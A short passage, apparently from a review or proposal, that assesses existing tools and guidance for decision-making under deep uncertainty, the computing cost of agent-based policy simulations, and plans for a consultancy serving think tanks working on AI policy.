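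The tools cover every main part of an analysis, and most are not tied to one field, so researchers working on AI would not have to write their own search algorithms first. The guidance is less complete. Much of it is introductory, with some bias towards water, and little of it explains how to carry out particular methods. Schlumberger and colleagues also report persistent problems in scaling the tools up. They surveyed people already in the field, so their survey is better evidence of what tools and guidance exist than of why others don't use them.

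The agent-based model that Reddel's follow-up describes would be hard to run enough times. If one run takes ten minutes, testing ten policies in 10,000 futures takes about 1.9 years on a single processor. A thousand processors could finish in 17 hours, but an evolutionary search would need many rounds of these tests. Reddel also warns that a long list of scenarios, caveats and trade-offs can overwhelm the people it is meant to help, who may find a single forecast easier to act on.

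The 2026 proposal predicts that AI will reduce the cost of writing the software, so meetings with clients would become a larger share of the work. Many think tanks may not have the staff or time for these meetings, which the proposal calls a major risk. The proposed consultancy would therefore look for clients before building its model.
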